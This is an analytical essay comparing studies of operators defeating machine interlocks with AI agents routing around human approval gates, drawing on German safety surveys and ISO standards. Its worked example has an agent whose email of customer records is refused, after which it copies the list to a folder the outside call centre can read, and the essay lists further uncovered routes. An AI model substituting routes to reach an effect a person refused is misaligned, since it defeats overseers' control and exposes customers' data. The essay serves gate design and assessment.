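# What interlock defeat studies teach about AI agents routing around human approval gates

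## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as reading and writing files, running commands, sending messages, and making payments. People who deploy agents often put some of these actions behind an approval gate, a rule that holds an action until a person, or a checker acting for one, permits it. Gates usually cover only some of the actions an agent can take, so the agent may be able to get the same result as a gated action through one that nobody thought to gate.

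Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer records. An approval gate holds any email containing those records until a manager approves it. The agent is allowed to copy files between the company's shared folders without approval, and staff at an outside call centre can read one of those folders. An employee tells the agent to get the list of July complaints to the call centre. The agent drafts an email with the list attached, and the manager refuses it. The agent then copies the list into the folder that the call centre can read. The call centre now has the records even though the gate worked as intended.

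The company's rule applies to an *action class*, a group of actions that a rule treats together. In this case, the class is emails that contain customer records. The manager presumably cares about an *effect*, the change in the world that an action produces. Here, the effect is that outsiders can read the records. A *route* is any action or sequence of actions that produces a given effect. The email and the copy are both routes, but the copy is an *uncovered route* because no gate checks it.

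People write rules over action classes because software can recognise them, but the harm lies in an action's effects, which often depend on facts the action does not contain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, gives the example of a code upload, which can be routine or a leak depending on whether the repository is private or public.

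*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to build agents, lists the approval gate as a standard pattern but warns that people click "approve" by reflex when there are too many prompts, and that an agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. It recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person, based on how reversible they are and how much harm a mistake would do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system where coding agents help scientists run computing jobs, gives an example of such a compromise. An agent can edit files in the user's own project folders without a prompt, but it always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Using location to estimate an action's effect is sensible, but it can miss some effects, for instance when another program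 picks up a file from a permitted folder and acts on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states the more ambitious aim of judging an action by its real-world impact rather than by the text of the command.

### Defeat, substitution and ordinary tool choice

The agent in the example could, in principle, have delivered the list by changing its own permission settings so that emails no longer needed approval. That would have been *defeat*, which means making a safeguard inoperative or bypassing it, so that the system runs without the intended protection. Every later email would then have gone out unchecked. Instead, the agent copied the file and left the gate intact, so the gate would still stop the next email. This is *substitution*, which means switching from a gated route to one that has the same effect but that no gate covers.

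Now suppose the employee had only wanted a count of complaints per region, for internal use, and the spreadsheet program crashed. An agent that counts them with a short script has also changed tools, but nobody restricted the count. This is ordinary competence, and people who build agents want more of it. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from broken tools, includes a hint in its instructions to agents that different combinations of tools may accomplish the same part of a task.

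Substitution and ordinary competence can look identical to an observer, because in both cases one tool did not work and another did. The difference is whether someone restricted the effect, and the wording of a rule may not settle that. If the manager's rule exists because the company's email is unencrypted, and the call centre is an approved recipient, then the shared folder is a good alternative, perhaps the one the manager would have suggested. If the rule exists to keep records inside the company, copying them to that folder is a leak. Anyone counting substitutions therefore has to decide first which effect the gate is meant to restrict. A study that leaves this vague will count some good work as evasion, or the reverse.

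An agent can also be wrong about whether two actions are equivalent. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. The agent had treated an internal destination and a public one as interchangeable. This was not substitution, because no gate had blocked the original upload.

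Substitution can occur without intent, because the agent may not know who reads the folder. The word "shift" in the definition means that the gate must change which route the agent takes. An agent that would have used the shared folder anyway has exposed a gap in the rule, but the gate did not cause that choice. Measuring how much substitution a gate causes therefore requires knowing how often the agent takes the uncovered route when the other route has no gate.

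The line between defeating a gate and taking an action it doesn't cover is less clear than the definitions suggest, because an agent's permission settings are often stored in a file, and the gate may not cover file edits. *PegasusAI Studio* explains that it requires an approval prompt outside the project folders because an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent may do.

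### Denial and fault

Most of these agents run on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code around the model that calls outside tools for it and feeds back what they return. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before writing its next step. An approval gate comes after the request and before the harness runs the tool. If the gate refuses the request, the model receives the refusal as more text, in the same place where a crash report would appear.

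A *denial* is a refusal because an action is not permitted. A *fault* is a technical failure of an action that is permitted. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, contrast two replies that a web service might send. Code 503 means that the service is unavailable for the moment, and a second try may work. Code 403, sent because the request lacks a required credential, means that repeating the request will achieve nothing, since repetition cannot supply a missing permission. Their scheme assigns each kind of error its own next action:

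- after a temporary failure, make the same call again, provided that repeating it is safe (a payment that timed out may still have gone through);
- after an error that names a wrong value, correct the value and call again;
- after a permission denial, stop calling and tell the user.

Faults also allow a response that the scheme leaves out. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by making tools fail on purpose. It counts switching to an equivalent tool as correct when the original stays broken, and handing the problem to a person as correct once no working path remains. Taking another route to the same effect is therefore appropriate after a fault but not after a denial, because it would do what the person refused.

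An agent need not stop work at every denial. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of operation. In the system's most cautious settings, the agent either asks the user for the missing permission or skips the action. Anthropic instructs its coding agent to look for a safer path after a denial and not to try to route around the block. In the example, the agent could offer the call centre a list with the names and addresses removed. That changes the effect, so the manager's refusal does not obviously apply to it.

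A fault and a missing approval can be hard to tell apart in practice. Chen and colleagues include authentication errors among their simulated tool failures, which is reasonable, because an expired password can stop an action that everybody permits. But the error message may read much like a denial. Conversely, if an approval request times out because the manager is at lunch, the agent may see what looks like a fault, although nobody has approved the action.

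### Interlocks on machines

A milling machine cuts metal behind a door, using a tool on a fast-turning spindle. A switch on the door signals to the machine's controls whether the door is shut. The spindle cannot start while the door is open, and it stops if someone opens the door during a cut. *Guarding (general advice)*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells users to check for both. The switch is an *interlock*, a device that prevents a hazardous machine function under set conditions, usually while a guard is open. The wider term *safeguard* covers any guard or protective device on a machine, such as a fence or a light curtain, which stops the machine when a person breaks a beam.

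A fixed barrier with no door would protect better than an interlocked door. But SafeWork SA, the South Australian regulator, explains in *Hazards and risks* that a fixed barrier is often impracticable because people need to reach the dangerous area to clean it, set it up or maintain it. Interlocks are therefore used where people have to get in, and each entry requires stopping and restarting the machine. For an agent, the equivalent of a fixed barrier is removing the email tool altogether. People choose an approval gate, like an interlocked door, when they sometimes need the action.

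An operator defeats the interlock by disabling the switch so that the spindle turns with the door open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on the subject, defines defeat in broadly these terms. An operator substitutes by leaving the switch alone and taking the workpiece to an older machine that has no door.

### Learning by reward

Part of the evidence on agents comes from *reinforcement learning*, a way of training a program by trial and score. In the standard model, which the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the agent at each step receives some indication of the *state* s of its environment and chooses an *action* a. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number r, the *reward*. A *policy*, written π, maps states to actions, and the agent's job is to find the policy that earns the most reward over the long run. After each action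 the agent receives its reward and the next state, but no information about which action would have been best. The reward defines the goal, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it. Give the agent in the example a reward of 1 once the call centre has the list and 0 otherwise, and the copy to the shared folder earns as much as an approved email and more than a refused one. Nothing in that number reflects what the manager wanted. (Organisations also call their own restrictions policies; "rules" is the clearer word for those.)

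Developers also train language-model agents this way. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the language model is the policy. It receives text or images, its actions include tool calls and code, and it receives a reward only at the end, for completing the task.

### Where the comparison with machine operators holds

A milling machine operator and an AI agent are in similar positions in some respects. Each has a goal that someone else set, such as making a number of parts by the end of the shift or delivering a list by noon. Each meets a safeguard that takes time without advancing that goal, and each often has another way to reach the goal. If these conditions explain why operators get past interlocks, which needs its own evidence, we would expect agents to face some pressure to bypass approval gates.

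Operators and agents differ in other ways, some of which make an agent more likely to bypass a control and some less. An operator who runs the spindle with the door open risks injuring their own hands, which is a strong reason to leave the interlock alone. An agent faces no physical risk, and the harm from leaked records falls on the customers. The operator may also fear dismissal. A developer can retrain or withdraw an agent, but it is far from clear that this prospect restrains an agent as the fear of losing a job restrains a person. In both respects, agents have less to deter them. Fatigue, however, is probably a stronger pressure on operators, because opening the same door for the hundredth time in a shift wears on a person and nothing comparable builds up in an agent that files its hundredth request. With approval gates, the people who answer the prompts are the ones who tire. The agent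 can also get past the gate legitimately if a person approves its request, an option the operator mostly lacks because an interlock is built never to allow an open door.

Training by reward is the difference between operators and agents whose effect is hardest to predict. An operator's habits come from pay, workmates and near misses, while an agent's may come partly from a reward formula. Chen and colleagues use a formula that gives up to 1 for a completed task and at most 0.3 for an unfinished one, with deductions for long episodes and repeated calls. They deliberately left out any extra reward for stopping correctly when no path remains, because it could have taught the agent to give up too soon. That choice makes sense for faults, but whether persistence learned on faults carries over to denials is an empirical question. The answer could vary between models, since a developer can also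 train an agent to respect a refusal.

Another gap is that surveys of machines mainly record defeat, perhaps because an inspector can find a disabled switch, whereas moving a workpiece to the older machine leaves no trace on the guarded one. The question about agents is mainly about substitution, because a gate that covers only some classes of action leaves other routes open without any tampering. The rate of defeat is therefore a poor estimate of the rate of substitution, and could be too high or too low. Substitution takes less effort and leaves the safeguard looking intact, which should make it more common, but it requires a second route, which many workshops lack. Machine research can still help identify the conditions under which people find a safeguard worth getting past. Studies of people under partial rules, and of agents themselves, are needed to show whether those conditions also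 lead to substitution.

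## Surveys of defeated safeguards on machines

Accident records do not show how often operators defeat safeguards. When Germany's accident insurers looked into this in 2003, their statistics had no code for defeat, and accident reports did not list it separately. The insurers had to ask people instead, and the main figures now come from two German surveys.

The first is *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a report by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues for the insurers' federation, HVBG. The team could not inspect all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms in the scheme, so it used two questionnaires. In 2004 it gave a short one to inspectors and to people on the insurers' training courses, and got 940 back. Inspectors on routine visits completed the long one when they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out, which produced records of 202 machines.

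The second survey is *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, which DGUV, the federation's successor, published in 2024. A total of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, answered its 16 questions between 2020 and 2022. DGUV distributed the questionnaire through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the respondents selected themselves. In a note on this survey, DGUV still calls the first study the only systematic investigation of the subject, but the first project's summary page, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, describes that study as exploratory.

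### Estimates of how common defeat is

The short questionnaire of 2004 asked respondents to estimate what percentage of safeguards on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage temporarily. The answers averaged 14% and 23%, or 37% together, but varied widely, with standard deviations of about 15 and 20 percentage points. Because each question drew about 900 answers, the averages are precise to within about a point. They are still based on opinions, though, and the respondents could all have been wrong in the same direction.

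They may have guessed too high. The firms' own safety professionals put the total at about 32%, while the insurers' inspectors put it at 38%. The firms' professionals see the machines more often, though they may also think too well of their own workplace. In an interview for the report, a safety officer at a large Audi plant said that such high figures did not match the plant's experience.

Other evidence suggests that visual inspection alone would undercount defeated safeguards. In *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a later article on the study, Apfeld reports that accident investigators have arrived to find brand-new door switches on dirty, corroded machines. Switch manufacturers also told the study team in confidence that they sell far more of the separate door-mounted parts than of the matching switches. Some of these sales are presumably ordinary replacements. Neither observation shows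 how often safeguards are defeated.

The questions in the later survey were about machines instead of safeguards. Respondents estimated that 10% of machines had a permanently defeated safeguard and 17.2% had a temporarily defeated one.

| | Apfeld and colleagues | DGUV |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 2004 | 2020–2022 |
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | metalworking | all |
| Percentages refer to | safeguards | machines |
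| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The totals in the bottom row don't establish a decline, because the 2004 figure is a share of safeguards and the later one is a share of machines. If a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and 12 of the 40 safeguards are defeated, that is 30% of the safeguards, but they could be on as few as three machines or spread over all ten. The surveys also covered different industries. In the later one, respondents from wood and metal firms, the group closest to the earlier sample, estimated that 39.6% of machines had defeated safeguards, while those from the chemical industry estimated 22.4%. Nobody recorded how the defeated safeguards of 2004 were distributed across machines. If they were spread over 60% of metalworking machines, 39.6% would be a large improvement, but if they were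 concentrated on 40%, almost nothing has changed.

The later survey also asked how the frequency of defeat had changed over the past ten years, and 57.3% of respondents said it had become less common, while 18.5% said it had become more common. These answers are better evidence of a decline than the two totals, but they rely on memory.

### When operators defeat safeguards

In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setup, and 51.1% named repair. Results were similar in the short 2004 questionnaire, with fault clearing on the machine at 45% and setup at 40%. All of these tasks require a person to watch the machine closely or reach into it, often while something is moving, and opening an interlocked door stops the movement the person needs to see.

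Reported defeat also varies by type of safeguard. Of the respondents, 45.4% said movable guards, such as interlocked doors, are frequently or permanently defeated, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains. DGUV says the last figure is low because people find these devices less of a hindrance. A light curtain does nothing until someone breaks the beam, so there is no door to open and close every time. This is plausible, but Apfeld and colleagues note that these devices are also harder to defeat by simple means, and the survey data cannot separate the two explanations.

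In the field study of 202 machines, inspectors could tick several occasions for each defeat. They ticked setup for 101 machines and automatic mode, in which the machine runs its program without intervention, for 100. An operator should have little reason to open the door in automatic mode, and only about 15% of respondents to the short questionnaire had named it. Part of the explanation is that people often do not restore a safeguard after defeating it for a particular task. They left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of such cases, although about 90% of the defeats were quick to undo. The study probably exaggerates this, because an inspector visiting on an ordinary day is more likely to find a defeat that lasts for months than one that lasts ten minutes.

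DGUV also warns in its guidance that defeating a safeguard for a rare task can leave it permanently out of action. A safeguard that gets in the way only once a month may therefore be missing all month. Similarly, a user might switch off an agent's approval prompts for one tedious job and never switch them back on.

### Hindrance and missing operating modes

Many machines have a setup mode in which parts move slowly while the door is open and the operator holds down a button. On a machine without this mode, an operator who needs to watch a moving part up close cannot do so while the interlock is working. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a short article by members of the study team, reports that certain tasks on some machines were impossible without defeating a protective device.

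The report gives conflicting figures for how many defeated machines had no safe way for a person to intervene. According to the inspectors' forms, 60 of the 100 machines defeated for automatic running had none, as did 63 of the 82 defeated for setup and other special tasks. Elsewhere, the report puts the share at only 30 to 40%. That range probably comes from subtracting one total from another. Inspectors ticked automatic mode as an occasion for defeat on 100 machines and "safe solution available" for automatic mode on 70, which leaves 30. But the 70 appear to include machines that people had defeated for some other task. The machine-by-machine count is better, although a box that an inspector forgot to tick looks the same as a missing solution. Inspectors or company staff completed only about 31% of the forms on site, and the rest afterwards.

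Some computer-controlled lathes had a setup mode, but it turned the workpiece too slowly for polishing with emery cloth, so operators polished in automatic mode with the safeguard defeated. A safety officer at Meissner, a toolmaker, told the team that operators occasionally defeated safeguards during setup on enclosed milling machines that lacked the extra modes, and that machines with those modes allowed the same work without defeating them.

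People defeated safeguards to save time or to see better even when a safe method existed. Among such machines whose safeguards were defeated for automatic running, the forms listed slower work as a reason for 7 of 12 lathes and milling machines, and a blocked view for 5 of 8 machining centres. The team's engineers doubted the complaint about the view, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece whether the door is open or shut.

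The short questionnaire also asked respondents for explanations in their own words. Of the 1,605 reasons they gave, 43% concerned time (faster work, pressure to perform or higher output), and about 11% concerned ignorance or underestimation of the danger. These are mostly safety specialists' theories about operators, but the benefits listed on the field forms, some of them given by operators, are similar. Faster or more productive work appeared in about a quarter of the answers, a better view in a similar share, and work that required the defeat in just over 9%. The 68 forms that gave a figure put the extra time needed to clear a fault without defeating the safeguard at 59% on average. The typical estimate must be well below that, because a few answers of 200 to 600% raise the average.

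The Audi safety officer said that workers at older presses used to defeat the rear guard so they could remove scrap without stopping production. On the newer automated presses, the officer said, production ran more reliably and nobody had a reason to defeat the guard any more.

Outside Germany, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, asked safety staff at four companies to assess the incentives to bypass safeguards on their machines. Seven activities received the highest rating for probability of bypassing, and five of these involved adjusting, programming, unjamming or troubleshooting. At one company, staff recorded that all eight activities required removing a safeguard because no suitable operating mode existed. The study supports the German findings on motive, but it does not provide a rate of bypassing,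 because the ratings are judgements of likelihood and the companies were volunteers.

The field study is also limited because it examined only defeated machines. More than half of them dated from 1995 or later, and the authors suspect that new European rules, binding from that year, led manufacturers to enclose their machines. They may be right, but most machines in use may have been that recent anyway. Similarly, 60 of 100 defeated machines lacked a safe solution, but nobody counted how many intact machines lacked one, so the finding does not prove that such machines are defeated more often. The narrower claim that some tasks are impossible with the safeguard working does not need a comparison group.

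### How dangerous defeat looks to operators

Inspectors and operators both rated the danger from each defeat on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). The inspectors' ratings averaged 4.23 and the operators' averaged 2.53. The operator gave the lower rating in 121 of 178 cases. Nearly 90% of operators knew that the machine's safeguard was disabled, but only 7% felt unsafe using the machine. The study's psychologists attributed this to experience, since someone who has worked with the door open for years without an injury comes to regard it as harmless.

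The gap is probably real but smaller than these averages suggest. Inspectors answered the operator's section on 96 forms and operators on only 70, so much of the "operators' view" is what inspectors thought operators believed. The team found that the operators' rating did not differ significantly between forms completed with help from company staff and forms completed without it. The inspectors' own rating did differ, at 3.94 with that help and 4.5 without it. Using the 3.94 rating reduces the gap from 1.7 points to about 1.4.

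The scale was also easy to misunderstand. It ran from slight or no injury at the low end to death or permanent disability at the high end. An inspector thinking of the worst possible injury could mark 5 while an operator thinking of an ordinary day marked 2, even if they agreed about the facts.

Accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines and near misses on 13, though the authors caution that defeat did not necessarily cause them all. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news note on the later survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards. Respondents to that survey were asked only whether an accident had ever occurred at their firm, and about a quarter said yes, so the annual figure must come from a further calculation.

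If operators see little danger in an open door, as their danger ratings suggest, fear of injury does little to restrain them. An AI agent's lack of that fear is then a less important difference than it seems.

### Managers who know about it

In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior at their firm had known about a case of defeat, and only 16.9% gave a clear no. DGUV treats firms where a superior knew as tolerating defeat. Respondents from these firms estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% at firms that did not tolerate it. Permanent defeat was almost twice as common (10.9% against 5.7%), and the share of respondents who reported an accident was about twice as high (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence.

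Management may well have contributed to the defeat of safeguards, but several other things could produce the same numbers. Respondents reported whether a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and a manager who is aware of one may put a stop to it. Managers in firms with many defeated safeguards also have more chances to come across one, so defeat could cause awareness as well as the reverse. The same person supplied both answers, so a poor opinion of the firm could have influenced both. Small firms had a higher share of affected machines than large ones (37.1% against 23.1%), and their managers were more often aware of defeat (59.1% against 45%), so some of the apparent effect of management may be an effect of firm size.

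The report says that every respondent who considered defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional circumstances, came from a firm with fewer than 50 employees. This cannot be right, because those respondents made up 18.6% of the sample, or about 156 people, while firms of that size supplied only 14%, or about 117 people. An earlier passage says that almost all the tolerant answers came from people whose work is not explicitly related to safety, which is also impossible because that group had fewer than 60 people. These errors do not invalidate the report's other comparisons, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on them.

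In the field study, about 60% of the forms recorded that the firm tolerated defeat, and 14% that it expected operators to do it. According to about 83% of the answers to the operators' questions, the defeat benefited the firm. Pay depended on output for 28% of the machines and did not for 52%, so people defeat safeguards even without a direct financial reward for speed. Without figures for machines with intact safeguards, it is impossible to say whether such a reward makes defeat more common.

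### What carries over to approval gates

Of the three explanations, missing operating modes has the strongest evidence, because an inspector can check whether a machine has a setup mode. The evidence that hindrance leads to defeat is mainly self-reported, although safety specialists, operators and the Canadian researchers' volunteer companies give similar accounts. The evidence for tolerance is a correlation, and the causation could run either way. An agent would face something like a missing mode if a user told it to finish a task that needs approval while nobody was available to approve it. The machine data give good reason to expect trouble in that situation, but they concern people and do not show how an agent would respond.

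The surveys count safeguards or machines, so a machine counts once whether its operator defeats the interlock at every fault or once a year. Their rates therefore can't be transferred to agents. For agents, the useful figure would be the share of denials after which the agent reaches the forbidden effect some other way. An equivalent workshop study would have to count how often an interlocked door stopped an operator and record what the operator did next.

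The surveys also miss substitution. The first study defined its subject as making a safeguard inoperative, and the second asked about defeated safeguards, so neither covers an operator who moves the workpiece to an older machine without a door. This alternative is plausible, since respondents to the survey in Hutter's *Machinery Safety Survey Results* (2015) generally knew that used production equipment may lack safety features.

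Apfeld and colleagues describe something close to substitution. Some machines have a "process observation" mode, which lets a trained operator watch a cut with much of the protection reduced when there is no other way to do the job. They report that operators often misuse this mode where it exists, but give no count. If misuse means using the mode for work that could be done with the door shut, the interlock is intact and the operator has chosen a permitted mode in which it does not apply. Their remark suggests that adding an operating mode can remove one reason to defeat an interlock while opening a route that the interlock does not cover.

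The report also predicts that, as long as a machine can run only with its safeguards bypassed, countermeasures will only change how people bypass the safeguards. Euchner, a manufacturer of safety switches, agrees in its contribution to the report and calls a race against operators' creativity hopeless. Its opinion carries some weight because it sells tamper-resistant switches and had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But neither Euchner nor the researchers tested the prediction by making one method of defeat harder and counting what operators did instead.

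## What machine safety standards require of a safeguard

The committees that write standards for machine builders reached a view close to Euchner's. They hold that a designer should first remove the reasons for defeating a safeguard, and only then make it harder to defeat. This is engineering judgement, as ISO bases the principles of ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety, on experience of machine design, use and accidents. That is weaker evidence than a trial comparing injuries in workshops that follow the standard with injuries in workshops that do not.

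Formal compliance does not rule out defeat either. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports that half of the defeated machines in the German field study carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. The study did not include machines with intact safeguards, so it is unknown whether compliance makes defeat rarer.

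### Remove the hazard, guard it, then warn

ISO 12100 sets a fixed order for reducing risk, and each step deals with the risk left by the one before. The designer first changes the machine to remove or reduce the hazard, for example by moving the greasing points out of the danger zone, then adds guards and interlocks, and finally provides warning signs, signals and an instruction handbook. ISO's draft revision, which was open for public comment in July 2026, keeps this order and adds self-evolving AI behaviour to its clause on identifying hazards.

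The order makes sense because the later steps depend more on what people do. A warning works only if somebody heeds it, and a guard works only while it is in place. Once the design has removed a hazard, nobody can bring it back by taping down a switch. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, similarly notes that if the design has already reduced the risks, there may be no safeguard left to defeat.

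In the customer-records example, the first step would be to give the agent a copy of the complaints without names or addresses. The approval gate on email belongs to the second step. An instruction telling the agent not to send records outside the company is a warning, so it comes last, although it is the easiest of the three to implement. Removing the hazard also limits what the agent can do, since without a customer's phone number it cannot arrange for anyone to call the customer back.

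### Safety functions and failure on demand

An interlock protects people only if its switch, its wiring and the machine's controller all work. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such protection, and its general international standard is IEC 61508. Engineers start with a hazardous event, such as a hand touching a turning spindle, and define a *safety function*, which is what the control system must do to prevent that event. For the milling machine, whenever someone opens the guard, the control system must stop the spindle before a hand can reach it. The door switch is only one component of this function, and if a second door gives access to the same spindle, a switch on the first door is not enough.

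Engineers then set a target for the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. IEC 61508 has four levels. At the lowest, the function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, and the highest allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. This scale applies to functions needed no more than about once a year. For an interlock that operators use all day, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. An approval gate is also in constant use, but a probability per request is easier to measure, because a tester can submit known harmful requests and count how many the gate lets through.

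A gate that stops 90% of harmful requests has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, which just misses the lowest level. Even this comparison favours the gate, because worn contacts and broken wires fail more or less at random, whereas a manager who does not know that the call centre is an outside company will approve every request that is harmful for that reason. The 90% figure therefore depends on which requests the tester chose.

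The figure also covers only demands that reach the safety function. If an operator has taped down the door switch, opening the door makes no demand on the interlock, and any resulting injury does not count as a failure on demand. Similarly, when an agent copies the list to the shared folder, the email gate never receives a request, so the gate can meet its target even if the effect it should prevent happens every day.

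### Foreseeable defeat and its remedies

A separate standard, ISO 14119:2024, covers taped switches. It makes the designer responsible only for defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which means by hand or with readily available objects. Under the notes to the definition, these objects include coins, string, adhesive tape, spare parts of the switch and any tool that the operator needs for normal work. The designer therefore does not have to plan for an expert with special equipment.

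An agent's readily available objects are the tools it already has. Copying a file to a shared folder uses one of them in the ordinary way, so the designer of the email gate should have foreseen it. ISO 14119 covers only defeat, but its test of what a designer should foresee applies equally well to substitution.

The clause on remedies in the published ISO standard is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", and measures that make defeat harder come later in the clause. According to *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the designer first assesses the motivation to defeat, then reduces it by changing the design or adding operating modes, and then applies measures against foreseeable defeat. DGUV groups remedies under "prevent", "obstruct" and "identify".

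The goal of prevention is a machine whose safeguard does not noticeably get in the operator's way. On such a machine, every task has a safe operating mode, and the operator can interrupt production without losing much time or material. DGUV's checklist covers whether work can restart immediately after someone has opened the guard, and whether the half-finished workpiece is still usable. Even a brief stop can waste a lot of time and material if parts have to be scrapped and the machine is slow to restart. An approval gate has the same flaw if the agent loses its work whenever the manager is slow to answer.

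Obstruction includes permanently fastening the parts of a switch and using coded parts, which make the switch respond only to its own counterpart. DGUV considers obstruction necessary even on a well-designed machine, because people may defeat a safeguard for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material.

The control system detects defeat by checking whether the state of each safeguard fits what the machine is doing. If an operator has to open the door to remove each finished part, and the machine has made fifty parts without the switch registering an opening, something is wrong with the switch. The equivalent check for the agent is whether the call centre has gained access to the list anyway after the manager refuses the email. This would catch substitution as well as defeat. The gate's own log would not, because it would contain only a harmful request and a correct refusal.

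DGUV requires manufacturers to make new operating modes difficult or impossible to misuse in regular operation. Apfeld and colleagues reported misuse of the "process observation" mode, which shows why this requirement is needed.

### Rating the incentive to defeat

The motivation to defeat a safeguard is hard to reduce without knowing where it comes from. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, developed a method for finding out, which ISO 14119 includes in an annex as guidance. The assessor lists the machine's operating modes and safeguards, and then every task that people do in the area each safeguard protects. For each task and mode, the assessor answers two questions:

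- Does this mode permit the task?
- Can a person do the task without defeating the safeguard?

The assessor also rates what a person would gain by working without the safeguard, such as a faster pace or a better view. A rating of 0 means no benefit, + a minor one and ++ a substantial one. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) states that even the smallest benefit indicates an incentive. A "no" to the questions means the machine is unsafe, however low the benefits are. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* states that nobody may operate a machine with a high incentive for defeat.

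The lathes' setup mode turned too slowly for polishing, so the answer to the second question is "no", and the lathes fail the assessment without the assessor having to weigh benefits. If operators could polish safely but wanted a better view, the result would depend on whether the assessor rated the better view + or ++.

The ratings are personal judgements. *MaSeM*, DGUV's current web version of the method, calculates the incentive from benefits the user has classified. DGUV recommends that only people familiar with operating the machine do the assessment. The two yes-or-no questions are more reliable because a second person can check the answers by trying the task at the machine.

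### A tool with 72 incentives

The IFA method concentrates on the machine, so it says little about stress, habit or a manager who looks away. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah built a broader tool for machines already in use. They drew 72 possible incentives from the literature and grouped them under ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. For each activity, a safety practitioner records whether people bypass the safeguard and marks each incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant one. A spreadsheet then assigns a probability of bypassing, by rules that the *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* study sets out:

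| Level | Is the safeguard bypassed now? | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| High | yes | at least half are significant |
| Significant | yes | fewer than half are significant |
| Moderate | no | at least one, slight or significant |
| Low | no | none |

The top two levels are available only for safeguards that people already bypass, so the tool reports bypassing more than it predicts it, and the levels are not really probabilities. A safeguard that is still in use can rate no higher than moderate, whether there is one slight incentive to bypass it or forty significant ones. The rule about halves can also lower a rating when the assessor finds another incentive. An activity with two significant incentives and two slight ones rates high, but if the assessor finds a third slight one, the rating drops to significant. The tool also drops the IFA's strict test, because it counts a task that is impossible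 with the safeguard in place as just one incentive among 72. It is better suited to deciding which machines to fix first, which is how the researchers mainly use it.

Five practitioners tried the tool in four Quebec plants, on 18 machines and 37 activities. People were bypassing safeguards in 20 of the activities. In 18 of those 20, the practitioners listed convenience as an incentive, and in 17 they recorded that the work required removing the safeguard. The researchers report 82% satisfaction, which matches 18 "yes" answers out of 22 clear ones on a short questionnaire. All four companies said the probability levels were accurate, but nobody compared the levels with what operators did afterwards, and one of the companies also said the tool was not appropriate for estimating probability.

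The results depended heavily on who did the assessing. At the pulp and paper company, the practitioner listed the same two incentives for six of the eight activities. At the horticultural company, another practitioner listed 47 for a single activity, inspecting and troubleshooting the top of a press. The plants no doubt differ, but a gap this large probably reflects the practitioners' different judgments about what to list. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend involving operators and managers, since safety practitioners do not operate the machines. For an approval gate, the closest equivalent to asking the operator is to run the agent on the task and see what it does.

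### Assessing the gate on customer records

A company can assess its gate in the same way, starting from the effect it wants to prevent, which is that outsiders can read customer records. The agent in the example might have four routes to that effect:

- emailing the list to the call centre (gated);
- copying the list into a shared folder that the call centre can read (uncovered);
- giving the call centre access to a folder that already holds the list (uncovered);
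- pasting the complaints into a support ticket that call centre staff can open (uncovered).

The next step is to rate the incentive to avoid the email gate. The manager's availability has much the same effect as a machine's operating modes, which an agent lacks. The ratings below are guesses about an invented company.

| Task | Manager available | Manager away |
|---|---|---|
| Send complaint totals by region | 0, the gate does not apply | 0, the gate does not apply |
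| Send the list so that the call centre can phone customers | +, a short wait | impossible through the gate |
| Send the list after a refusal | not permitted | not permitted |

Under the IFA's rule, the "impossible" cell is enough to fail the gate. The manager might well approve the task, but for part of the day there is no permitted way to do it. Naming a deputy who can approve requests would fix that. In *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, a checklist by Otto (2019) for companies that use machines covers whether workers know whom to contact when they cannot do a job, and whether managers give priority to fixing reported incentives to defeat safeguards. The gate's refusal message could meet the first point by naming the person who can decide.

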